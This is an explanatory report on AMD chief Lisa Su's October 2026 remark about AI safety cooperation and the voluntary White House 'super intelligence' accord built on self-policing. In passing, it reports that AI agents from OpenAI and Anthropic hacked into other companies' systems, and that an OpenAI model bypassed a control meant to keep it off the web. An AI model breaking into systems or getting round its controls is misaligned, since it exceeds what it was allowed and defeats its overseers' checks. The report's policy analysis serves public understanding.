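# Lisa Su's October 2026 remark on AI policing itself

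## Lisa Su, AMD and the ways an industry can be regulated

On 6 October 2026 Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chip company AMD, told reporters in Taipei that the most important thing for AI safety was that "we work together as an ecosystem". Stan (2026) reported this for the news site The Next Web in *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply*, under a headline that had Su saying "that AI should police itself".

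Su is an electrical engineer, born in Taiwan and raised in New York, with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She worked at Texas Instruments, IBM and Freescale before joining AMD in 2012. She became chief executive in October 2014, when AMD's market value was less than $3 billion, and has chaired the board since 2022. Joe Biden appointed her in 2021 to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that can recommend policy but not make it, and Donald Trump named her to his own council in March 2026. She told the reporters in Taipei that she had attended Trump's White House AI summit the week before, according to Newtalk's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發 蘇姿丰：創新與安全可並行* (2026).

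### What AMD sells, and who makes it

AMD designs processors and earns most of its revenue from two product lines. EPYC chips are central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run servers. Instinct chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) sold as AI accelerators, chips designed to train or run AI models. AMD's main rival is Intel in CPUs and Nvidia in GPUs. AMD also sells chips for personal computers, game consoles and industrial equipment. Its Helios product is a cabinet-sized system that combines its GPUs, CPUs and networking.

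AMD is now mostly a data-centre company, mainly because of AI. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, up 45% on a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍 明年收入占比将破80%* (2026). Data-centre products brought in $8.5 billion, PCs and gaming $3.7 billion, and embedded chips $1.1 billion. AMD (2026) reported $34.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that the data centre's share of revenue rose from 47% to 64% in a year. Management expects that share to pass 80% in 2027, while PC and gaming sales are shrinking.

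AMD sells Instinct chips to a few very large customers. Su told analysts in November that the lead customers for Helios included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. AI also drives AMD's CPU business. Su called AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud", and cloud companies are buying EPYC servers to run them.

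AMD does not manufacture any of this. It gave up its factories in 2009 and relies mainly on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. To build an accelerator, TSMC first etches the circuits onto silicon wafers. Memory makers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. A step called advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one component. A shortage at any stage limits how many accelerators AMD can ship. Supplies of wafers and memory are both tight, and the price of high-bandwidth memory is rising.

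Su spent 6 October visiting the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn, Quanta, Asus and Acer, then went on to TSMC in Hsinchu. AMD now plans its production three to five years ahead and is trying to secure wafers, memory and factory capacity in Taiwan and South Korea, according to IBTimes UK's *AMD to Substantially Increase Chip Supply in 2027* (2026). In Taipei she repeated a pledge from May to put more than $10 billion into Taiwan, which Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026) describes as investment in the island's supply chain.

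### AMD's stake in the pace of AI

Su said in Taipei that AMD had raised its output during 2026 but demand still exceeded it, and that supply would grow substantially in 2027. Investors had already priced in much of this. AMD's shares rose about 30% in September, taking its market value past $1 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *苏姿丰：AI芯片需求非常旺盛，AMD将持续大幅扩产* (2026).

It has since fallen well below that level, and the evidence is in the terms of AMD's largest contracts. In October 2025 AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs. The industry measures such orders by the electricity the chips will draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. As part of the deal AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) cites AMD's filing with the US securities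 regulator, which sets the terms at up to 160 million shares for one cent each, or at most $1.6 million in total. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as its purchases grow towards the full 6 gigawatts and AMD's share price passes set targets. AMD later announced a 6-gigawatt deal with Meta, which also received a warrant.

Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ*, valued the stock behind each warrant at about $72.6 billion on 24 November, assuming that both customers earn every share, which works out at about $454 a share. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, reports that OpenAI and Meta would together own about a sixth of AMD if they exercised the warrants in full, which implies that AMD has some 1.6 billion shares today. At that share price, AMD was worth around $730 billion in late November. The trillion-dollar figure was right for the week Su spoke but is now out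 of date.

Most of AMD's business with OpenAI and Meta is still to come. Deliveries began only in the third quarter of 2026, and AMD then booked its first large charge for the warrants, a non-cash $1.097 billion, or 66 cents a share. In effect, AMD is giving its two biggest accelerator customers a rebate in shares. On 16 November the cloud company TensorWave announced that OpenAI had reserved 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity for six years. That is about 8% of the 6-gigawatt plan, but the companies have not disclosed whether it counts towards that total. TensorWave runs 35 megawatts today, and the first of the new capacity is due in 2027.

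In its deal with Anthropic, by contrast, AMD is the investor. It will invest up to $5 billion in the company and has agreed to supply it with up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs, James (2026) reported in July in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027.

The three agreements add up to as much as 14 gigawatts, while the AMD deployments planned for 2027 come to about 3. So most of what AMD hopes to sell depends on its customers still building quickly in 2028 and after. A law that slowed the training of new models, or made developers wait for approval before releasing them, could shrink or delay those orders, which gives Su a commercial interest in how the AI industry handles safety. Such a law would bind AMD's customers, which are also its likely part-owners and, in Anthropic's case, a company AMD has agreed to invest in.

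That interest is easy to overstate. While demand exceeds supply, a rule that slightly reduced orders would shorten AMD's backlog before it cut sales. Much of the equipment runs finished models for paying users, and limits on training would affect that work less. A serious accident with an AI system could also hurt AMD's sales more than a moderate law would, which gives Su a commercial reason to want safety as well as speed. Her stake doesn't make her argument wrong, but it is a reason to test it against evidence from elsewhere.

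### The World Labs purchase

On 28 September, eight days before the Taipei remarks, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. The two-year-old company was co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist best known for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped make modern AI possible. World Labs builds world models. Unlike language models, which learn from text, these learn from video and other records of physical space to predict how objects move. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives robots and self-driving cars as the likely uses.

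AMD's venture arm had invested in World Labs in two earlier funding rounds, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*, and the two companies had worked together on running World Labs' models on AMD chips. The purchase closed on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). Li is now AMD's chief scientist. She reports directly to Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

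Until this deal, AMD could speak about AI safety as a supplier, because rules for model developers would have applied to its customers. Now it employs a team that trains models, and Li will lead its model research. Su told reporters in Taipei that AMD was innovating at every layer, from the hardware to the models. If the industry writes its own rules, AMD can expect to be among the companies that both write them and have to follow them.

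The change is so far smaller than the price suggests. World Labs does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic in large language models, and nothing in the accounts of the deal indicates that its systems are frontier models of the kind most proposed AI laws would cover. AMD's stated reason for buying it is largely that a company that trains its own models learns sooner what the next generation of hardware must do. AMD is following Nvidia, its larger rival, which had already built its own world models.

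### Four kinds of regulation

"Police itself" has a fairly definite meaning, unlike "work together", which is very vague. The difference is easier to see in an example outside AI, such as a town where diners keep falling ill because restaurants store food in warm fridges.

In *self-regulation*, or self-policing, companies in an industry set, check and enforce their own rules without being legally required to. For example, a town's restaurants might form an association and agree to keep every fridge below 5°C. Members inspect one another's kitchens, and a restaurant that fails has to take the association's sticker out of its window.

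In *co-regulation*, the industry writes or administers the rules, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. The association still drafts the fridge rule and inspects the kitchens, but the city's health office has to approve the text and can fine a kitchen that the association has let off.

Under *government coordination*, a public body brings companies together and advises them but cannot compel them. The health office invites the owners to a monthly meeting, tells them about the latest outbreak and recommends 5°C. An owner who thinks 8°C is fine doesn't have to attend or follow the advice.

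*Binding regulation* means rules set by law that a public authority enforces with penalties. The city council makes 5°C a legal limit. Inspectors arrive unannounced, and a kitchen that fails pays a fine or closes.

| Kind | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The restaurants' association | The association, or an inspector it hires | The association, at most by expelling a member |
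| Co-regulation | The association, with the city's approval | The association, under the city's eye | The association first, then the city |
| Government coordination | Nobody; the city only gives advice | Nobody | Nobody |
| Binding regulation | The city council | City inspectors | The city or a court, by fine or closure |

AMD sells chips to AI companies. A safety rule for those companies would not apply to the chips, but AMD does well when new AI companies can start quickly and badly when they wait months for a licence. Since November, AMD has also owned a small AI company.

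Some real arrangements are hard to classify, including several in AI. Suppose the association hires a respected outside laboratory to test the fridges. The AI equivalent is an independent auditor, which checks whether a company's safety controls work as the company says. This is an improvement, since the laboratory has less reason to overlook problems. But it is still self-regulation if the association picks the laboratory, pays it and decides what happens after a bad result. The scheme becomes co-regulation when a public authority has the power to act on the findings. Even if the authority rarely uses that power, members behave differently when they know it exists.

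Government involvement doesn't by itself show that regulation is binding either. The Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced on 4 October, has official leaders and the president's backing, but Stan notes that it has no statutory authority or budget. On those facts, it belongs under government coordination. The European Commission has been able since 2 August to inspect AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is binding regulation.

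The table has no row for cooperation between rivals because cooperation need not involve a rule. Two restaurant owners who warn each other about a bad batch of chicken are cooperating, and this makes the town safer, but neither has promised anything or can punish the other for keeping quiet next time. Cooperation can grow into self-regulation once the owners agree on a standard and a penalty for breaking it. But if all the restaurants agreed to close on Mondays so that the cooks could clean, a competition authority might ask whether they had formed a cartel. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could face the same question.

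## What Su said in Taipei and how it was reported

It is hard to tell which of these arrangements Su had in mind, because very little of what she said was quoted word for word. She took questions, many of them about chips, at the door of a Taipei hotel during a one-day visit. The hotel was probably the Mandarin Oriental, where the chairmen of Foxconn and Asus came to see her that day, according to 三立新聞網's *蘇姿丰快閃來台！聚焦台廠供應鏈產能 鴻海、華碩董座親赴會談*. She was due later that day in South Korea, home of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

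### Who reported it

No recording or full transcript of the exchange seems to be public, so any reconstruction depends on reports from Reuters, Bloomberg and Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA). AsiaOne carried the Reuters report as *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). CNA published two articles. The first, *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要* (吳, 2026), covers Taiwan and chip supply. The second, which Newtalk ran about an hour and a half later, gives the fullest account of the questions and answers about AI.

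Bloomberg summarised Su's remarks, and Stan then summarised Bloomberg's account in The Next Web, citing it as the source. The Next Web's headline is therefore two steps removed from what Su said. Cailian, a Chinese financial news service, probably used Bloomberg's account too, since its report on the portal 凤凰网 makes the same claims about Su's views on safety.

CNA wrote in Chinese but printed some of Su's English phrases in brackets, so she presumably answered in English. These reports preserve only three of her English phrases about AI's dangers and what to do about them: "incredibly good for the world", "I don't really believe that" and "we work together as an ecosystem". The rest is paraphrase or translation, including "important step", which two of the agencies apply to different things.

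### What she told the reporters

Reporters asked whether AMD and its Taiwanese partners had a plan for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Su said that geographic diversity was good for business but that Taiwan was "absolutely critical" to the chip supply chain. 吳's report does not mention a plan. Su was also asked about the big technology companies that are thinking of building their own chip factories, and she said AMD would keep relying on partners. Asked whether TSMC had discussed a possible investment in Texas with AMD, she "did not answer directly", according to AsiaOne, and talked about AMD's need for more advanced wafers.

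According to CNA, the questions about AI began with signs that some models had stalled and with talk of an AI bubble. "I don't really believe that," Su replied. She said AI was useful to the whole world and could help solve many of society's problems. But with any new technology, she said, the industry had to be clear about the possible harmful effects, so it had real work to do on safety as well as innovation. She then made the remark about the ecosystem. CNA's version adds that companies should learn from one another, while Cailian's adds that the goal is AI that is both very capable and very safe.

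Someone then asked about the calls for a slowdown from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. The question was awkward because both companies buy AMD's chips. Su neither agreed with the two men nor said they were wrong. She said that introducing a new technology means getting it to market quickly and making it safe, and that the industry could do both at once. She added that competition was still fierce, and that companies had to work together on safety while innovating as fast as they could.

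Su's answer amounted to a polite no. It was close to what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said at the White House a week earlier, when he denied any conflict between innovation and safety, according to 東森美洲電視's *白宮AI峰會!川普簽署AI憲法 把AI改成SI*. The question Su was asked included only part of Altman's position. On the day she spoke, 凤凰网's *涉及超级智能，特朗普最新发声* (2026) reported that Altman thought AI's benefits were large enough to justify accepting some of its risks, and that he wanted the technology open to the public rather than controlled by a few laboratories.

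The last of the three exchanges bears most on the headline. CNA's reporter describes its subject as the American government's role in governing and regulating AI, together with Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. Su answered that the previous week's White House summit was an important step forward for the industry. She said that AI and superintelligence were extremely powerful technologies and that their development had to continue, but that coordination and cooperation among the leading companies mattered just as much. She thought the Force and the work around it would help the industry coordinate well. In CNA's account, she did not name any law, regulator or penalty.

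### Where the accounts differ

| Point | Reuters | CNA | Cailian, probably after Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits | AI could be "incredibly good for the world" | AI is useful and can help solve society's problems | AI is very good for the world |
| AI's dangers | Companies must stay mindful of the risks | The industry must be clear about possible harmful effects | Su doesn't think AI will harm people as some fear, but wants companies to cooperate to make sure |
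| "I don't really believe that" | Not quoted | Her answer on stalled models and a bubble | Not quoted |
| The "important step" | The White House summit | The White House summit | The Super Intelligence Force |
| Calls for a slowdown | Not mentioned | Speed and safety are possible together | Not mentioned |

The Next Web's report matches Cailian's on both AI's dangers and the important step. If both outlets relied on Bloomberg, their agreement adds little evidence, because the two reports come from one source.

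The reports disagree more seriously about what Su said on the dangers of AI. Stan reports that she doesn't believe AI will harm people, as others in the industry have suggested it might. Reuters and CNA report no such statement. CNA reports that she flatly denied a different claim, that AI had stalled or become a bubble.

Both versions probably come from the same answer, because CNA's account gives the denial first, then AI's usefulness and the need to work together, and Cailian's report has the same ideas close together. If so, the reporters heard the same sentence but disagreed about what "that" meant. CNA's reading is better supported, because only CNA reports the question. Cailian's text also gives it some support, since the passage on harm comes right after a sentence about investors who worry about overcapacity, debt and regulation, which is much closer to a bubble than to a catastrophe.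 Without a recording, the meaning can't be settled, because a reporter could have combined several worries into one question, or Su could have dismissed a bubble at one moment and mass harm at another.

The differences between the reports matter less than they seem to, because none of them has Su saying that AI is harmless. Reuters and CNA both report that she warned about risks. Even Cailian reports that she called on companies to cooperate so that AI does no harm, which she would have no reason to do if she thought harm was impossible. She most likely expects AI to turn out well if the companies do the work. The Next Web's sentence, read on its own, makes her sound much more complacent.

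Su was probably describing the summit when she said "important step". Reuters and CNA, reporting separately, both say so. According to CNA, the question covered the Force and she brought up the summit in her reply, so a reporter taking notes at a hotel door could easily have attached the phrase to the Force instead. A recording could still show that she used it for both.

Which it was matters little for judging her views, because CNA reported that she approved of the Force in the same answer. If she had praised only the summit, the evidence that she welcomed a government body would be much weaker, because the summit produced promises by companies.

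AMD did not make those promises, which were the main commitments of the meeting Su was praising. The AsiaOne report wrongly suggests that it did, by saying that companies attending the summit agreed to work with independent auditors. Six companies signed the accord, including Nvidia. *〈那夜，矽谷巨頭們在白宮演了一場「國王的新衣」〉*, an opinion column by 陳 (2026), lists Su among the guests who attended without signing, alongside Amazon's Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft and Palantir. The list of signatories in 凤凰网 also leaves out AMD.

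### Where "police itself" came from

Most outlets put chips in their headlines. AsiaOne, IBTimes UK and TechSpot's *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* all led with AMD's supply plans, while Focus Taiwan led with investment in Taiwan. Newtalk's headline for its second CNA article quoted Su as saying that innovation and safety can go together. Bloomberg's headline seems to have been about cooperation, since the link to its report in Stan's article contains the words "urges AI firms to cooperate". The wording about policing appears to be The Next Web's own.

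Stan's article makes it fairly clear how the phrase got there. It contrasts Su's remarks with the European Commission's new powers to inspect and fine AI companies, so Su has to represent self-regulation. It also cites Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, who said in September that self-regulation does not work and that the industry's own safety warnings may be partly a way to attract investors. The summary above the text is more careful. It says that Su urged the industry to work together "rather than naming any regulator", which is true on every account. A few lines later, Stan writes that Su proposes cooperation "instead of rules", which goes further because it implies that she had considered rules and preferred something else.

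"AI" in the headline means the AI industry. Stan's article is about companies throughout, and the "we" in Su's sentence can only refer to people and the firms they work for. A reader could reasonably misread the headline as saying that AI systems should supervise themselves, since developers do use AI models to monitor other AI models.

A speech Su gave to Massachusetts Institute of Technology graduates in May 2026 supports the same reading. *AMD CEO Lisa Su tells grads they shape the future, not AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that she told them AI "can't take responsibility for the outcomes". She said it also couldn't decide which problems were worth solving or make the hard judgments when data was missing, and that those were "actually our responsibilities". Someone who holds that view is unlikely to want AI systems left in charge of their own safety. But the speech doesn't show who she thinks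 should supervise the companies. She was telling young engineers to use powerful tools with judgment and a sense of purpose, and a supporter of strict laws could have given the same advice.

### Whether the headline is fair

None of these reports describes Su rejecting regulation. She did not mention binding regulation. She asked for cooperation between rivals and approved of government coordination, which is a weaker role for government.

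There is a good case for the headline. According to CNA, a reporter had just asked Su about the government's role in regulating AI. She could have said that the industry needed clear laws, as some of its executives do, but she talked about coordination among leading companies. Her omission of the government's role is more significant because the reporter had just asked about it.

What she praised also supports the headline. 三立新聞網 reported that Trump had used the White House lunch to argue for industry self-regulation over heavy government rules, and 東森美洲電視 described self-regulation as the subject of the meeting. The resulting accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Force's leader may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Together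 with her wish to keep innovating at full speed, this suggests that companies would look after safety among themselves while the government encourages them. Many people would call that an industry policing itself, and a headline writer has only about a dozen words to describe it.

Some of this defence is weaker than it looks. Daws wrote two days after Su spoke, and nothing indicates that Su had a self-regulatory organisation in mind. She could also approve of a meeting without adopting the host's theory of regulation, especially since her company's exports depend on that host's government. She didn't mention law, but she had also sidestepped the question about TSMC and Texas in the same session. She may simply avoid taking sides in public on other people's unsettled decisions, such as whether Congress should regulate AMD's customers.

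A more basic problem is that the headline credits Su with a scheme she never described. She asked companies to work together and learn from one another, which is less than self-regulation, and she proposed no rules, checks or penalties. The headline also leaves out the government, although she praised a government body in one of her few answers on the subject.

Cooperation is also compatible with law. Suppose a restaurant owner in the town with the warm fridges tells a reporter that the most important thing is for all the restaurants to work together on food safety, and that the health office's new monthly meeting will help. Even if the owner privately dreads inspectors, the local paper couldn't report from this remark that the owner wants restaurants to police themselves, because an owner who supported inspections could have said the same thing.

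The wording of The Next Web's headline makes this worse because it uses "says" for two claims, that demand is outrunning supply and that AI should police itself. Su said the first in nearly those words. The second is a reasonable guess at what she would prefer, but a reader has no way to know that it is an interpretation. A headline saying that Su favoured a light touch, or that she had avoided the subject of regulation, would have been open to argument but fair.

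Neither Su nor AMD seems to have clarified the remark since, and the time stamps on The Next Web's article show no revision after publication. Little can be concluded from this, because companies seldom dispute a single outlet's headline, particularly when the article quotes their chief executive accurately.

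## Self-policing under the White House accord of September 2026

The summit that Su praised while in Taipei took place on 29 September 2026. Its main result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document in which six AI companies promised to check their most advanced models in four ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

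"Superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses human ability. Trump prefers to use it for all AI, and on the day of the summit he signed an order for federal agencies to use it in official documents. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord's title follows his usage. The promises therefore cover the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

### Who signed

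Trump signed the accord, as did five chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Sam Altman was giving a speech at the company's developer conference that day, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

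*Trump's AI summit* (Kumar, 2026) confirms that Su attended and also lists Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom. Neither signed the accord. AMD doesn't seem to have joined since. Administration officials met the accord's companies on 3 December, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, lists the same six companies.

AMD does not seem to have explained why it stayed out. It probably did so because the accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and AMD did neither. Its agreement to buy World Labs was only a day old. But this doesn't fully explain who signed. Microsoft and Amazon also build large models, and their representatives attended but did not sign. Nvidia signed, although it makes most of its money from chips.

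### The four layers

The accord's text fills one page, with the signatures on another. It begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text. The companies then commit to "four layers of controls and audits".

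The bottom layer is a set of internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended) during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to keep its models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". This is the most specific line in the accord, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. The other commitments are loose. Each company designs the controls, runs them and sees the results. The accord sets no capability level, in biology for example, at which a company must hold a model back, so two companies could test for the same danger in different ways and both comply.

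Each company also appoints an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The accord's text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, says companies must "empower" this team. It leaves each company to decide whether the team can stop a training run, which would make it a real check, or can only write memos and rely on executives to read them. As Basu notes, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

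Each company also promises to "partner with" an independent external auditor or evaluator, which it chooses and hires, to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The audit could be the most valuable of the four layers, but its scope is much narrower because the company itself decides what is intended. Suppose a company decides to test its models for knowledge of chemical weapons once a year, although it releases a new model every two months. If the annual test took place on time and worked perfectly, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended. The accord does not commit anyone to asking whether an annual test is enough.

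An independent committee of the company's board of directors is at the top. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must make sure the company fixes whatever they find. "Independent" directors normally don't work for the company or have large business ties to it, but they still owe it their loyalty, and its controlling shareholder may have put them on the board. Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so he can in effect choose the directors who oversee him.

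Under the four layers, only the board committee receives the findings. A company doesn't have to publish an audit, send it to the government or show it to the other signatories. It has to repair its own controls when they fail, but the accord contains no fine or expulsion procedure if it doesn't. The signatories nevertheless wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. It is hard to see how reports that only a few directors read could give the public much confidence. A company could choose to publish its audits, which would help.

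The design resembles the way listed companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. The AI companies adopted this structure without the laws that back it in finance. American listed companies have to publish audited accounts that follow common standards, and an executive who knowingly certifies false ones can go to prison.

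### Meetings and a possible law

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. Su asked for something very similar in Taipei a week later, when she said that companies should learn from one another. They could build on existing work. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for AI safety audits that a startup, AIUC, released in 2025 with advice from several prominent AI companies.

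In the other passage, which is about law, the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they would take the steps whether or not anyone required them to. Basu calls the reference to law vague, which is fair, since the text gives no date for codifying the steps and names no event that would prompt it. The passage also refers to "these steps", so the law it allows for would make internal controls and audits compulsory. Requiring a developer to get a licence before releasing a model would be a different and much stronger measure.

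Even so, the sentence weakens the reading of Su's remark as a rejection of binding regulation. The accord leaves room for such regulation, so someone can endorse the accord without opposing regulation. Amodei signed, and he and Altman have both pushed for government guardrails, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

### "Tremendous self-policing"

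After lunch, Trump answered reporters' questions in the White House driveway with the executives standing behind him. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he said, adding that the companies understood "that they have to self-police". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) quoted both remarks in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and other outlets repeated the term. The writer of The Next Web's headline about Su, which appeared a week later, may well have taken the idea of AI policing itself from this coverage. If so, the writer credited Su with the president's phrase.

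Trump also said that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The comparison doesn't fit very well, because courts can enforce a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as voluntary. When a reporter asked why the rules weren't tougher, Trump replied that the chief executives "love" America, according to Kanchwala.

The choice of voluntary promises was deliberate. Earlier that day, Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and promised that the government wouldn't support calls for guardrails. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

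David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Sacks was defending his employer's policy, but he had a point, because a chief executive who has signed a public document beside the president will be more embarrassed to have no auditor than one who has promised nothing. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters it was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

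Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, gave Rugaber and colleagues a more independent defence of the accord. He said that it was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and that innovation includes work on making models safer. He is right about the safety work, because researchers looking for better ways to contain a model need room to experiment, and a badly written law could fix today's methods in place. But the accord contains little regulation to balance against that freedom since, as Mascellino notes, it creates no new regulatory requirements.

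Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia said it was crucial that the leading laboratories' intentions matched the interests of the American public, and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improve. OpenAI's disclosures support Jia's scepticism. Top laboratories already had internal controls before the accord, and Deutscher reports that the OpenAI model behind one of the break-ins had bypassed a bottom-layer control meant to keep it off the web.

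Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, went further, saying that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms was through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, whose unsafe decisions harm everyone else. This argument is about incentives, because a company that releases a model early gets the extra revenue while other people bear part of the damage if something goes wrong. An audit that only the company's directors see does little to change that incentive.

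The argument is strong, but "only" overstates it. The day before the summit, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no American regulator had ordered it to. Companies sometimes stop themselves, especially after a scandal, when another accident would be very expensive. But the accord can't make a company stop when its managers think the risk is worth taking, and those are the cases that worry Jia and Pascal.

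The accord's effect also depends on what the companies were doing before. Rugaber and colleagues report that the signatories had already taken some of the steps in some form or had promised to. The controls were the least new, at least at the top laboratories. If the accord makes companies safer, it will probably do so by adding outside auditors and board committees at companies that lacked them.

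### The Super Intelligence Force

On the driveway, Trump said that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name an official to lead AI policy. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Clayton as its leader and Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Clayton oversees the American spy agencies as director of national intelligence, and he ran the country's securities regulator during Trump's first term. The Force probably replaced the committee, though Trump had given few details about it.

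By December it also had three vice chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, with Clayton as the chair. In 2025 Trump had put Michael in charge of research at the Pentagon, Kupor in charge of the federal personnel office, and Ferguson in charge of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. So every member these reports name had worked for the president before joining.

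A president can tell his own officials to meet and work on a subject without Congress, but he needs Congress to create an agency with its own money and the power to give companies orders. Stan's October article noted that the Force had neither statutory authority nor a budget. Without these, it can't inspect a laboratory against the company's wishes, fine the company or take a model off the market.

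Its influence comes from its members, who run parts of the government that matter to the companies. The companies want federal contracts, electricity for data centres and, in Nvidia's case, permission to export chips, so they have more reason to comply with a polite request from these members than with one from a private association. But the companies can influence the government too. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't show that the donation bought gentle terms for OpenAI, but it is a reason to prefer a supervisor whose duties are set out in law, since such a body has less freedom to favour its friends.

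### Guardrails in November, deadlines in December

Trump's language changed more than his policy did during the autumn. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and at the end of that month he was still rejecting guardrails. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The two November statements are consistent if "guardrails" means voluntary measures like the accord, but hard to reconcile if it means laws with penalties.

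The accord set no dates, so for two months the companies could take the four steps whenever they liked. On Thursday 3 December, the Force's leaders met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
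| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | Board committee |

These dates are the accord's main visible result so far. By 6 December none of the six seems to have named an auditor under the accord or published an audit, and the regular meetings on standards don't seem to have produced any. No deadline has passed, so it is too early to call this a failure.

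The timetable oddly requires a company to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the company against. Those standards are internal, so the country could end up with six different sets. The companies have promised only to "aim" for a board meeting. As Stan points out, the accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, receive the first report in 2028 and still meet its deadline.

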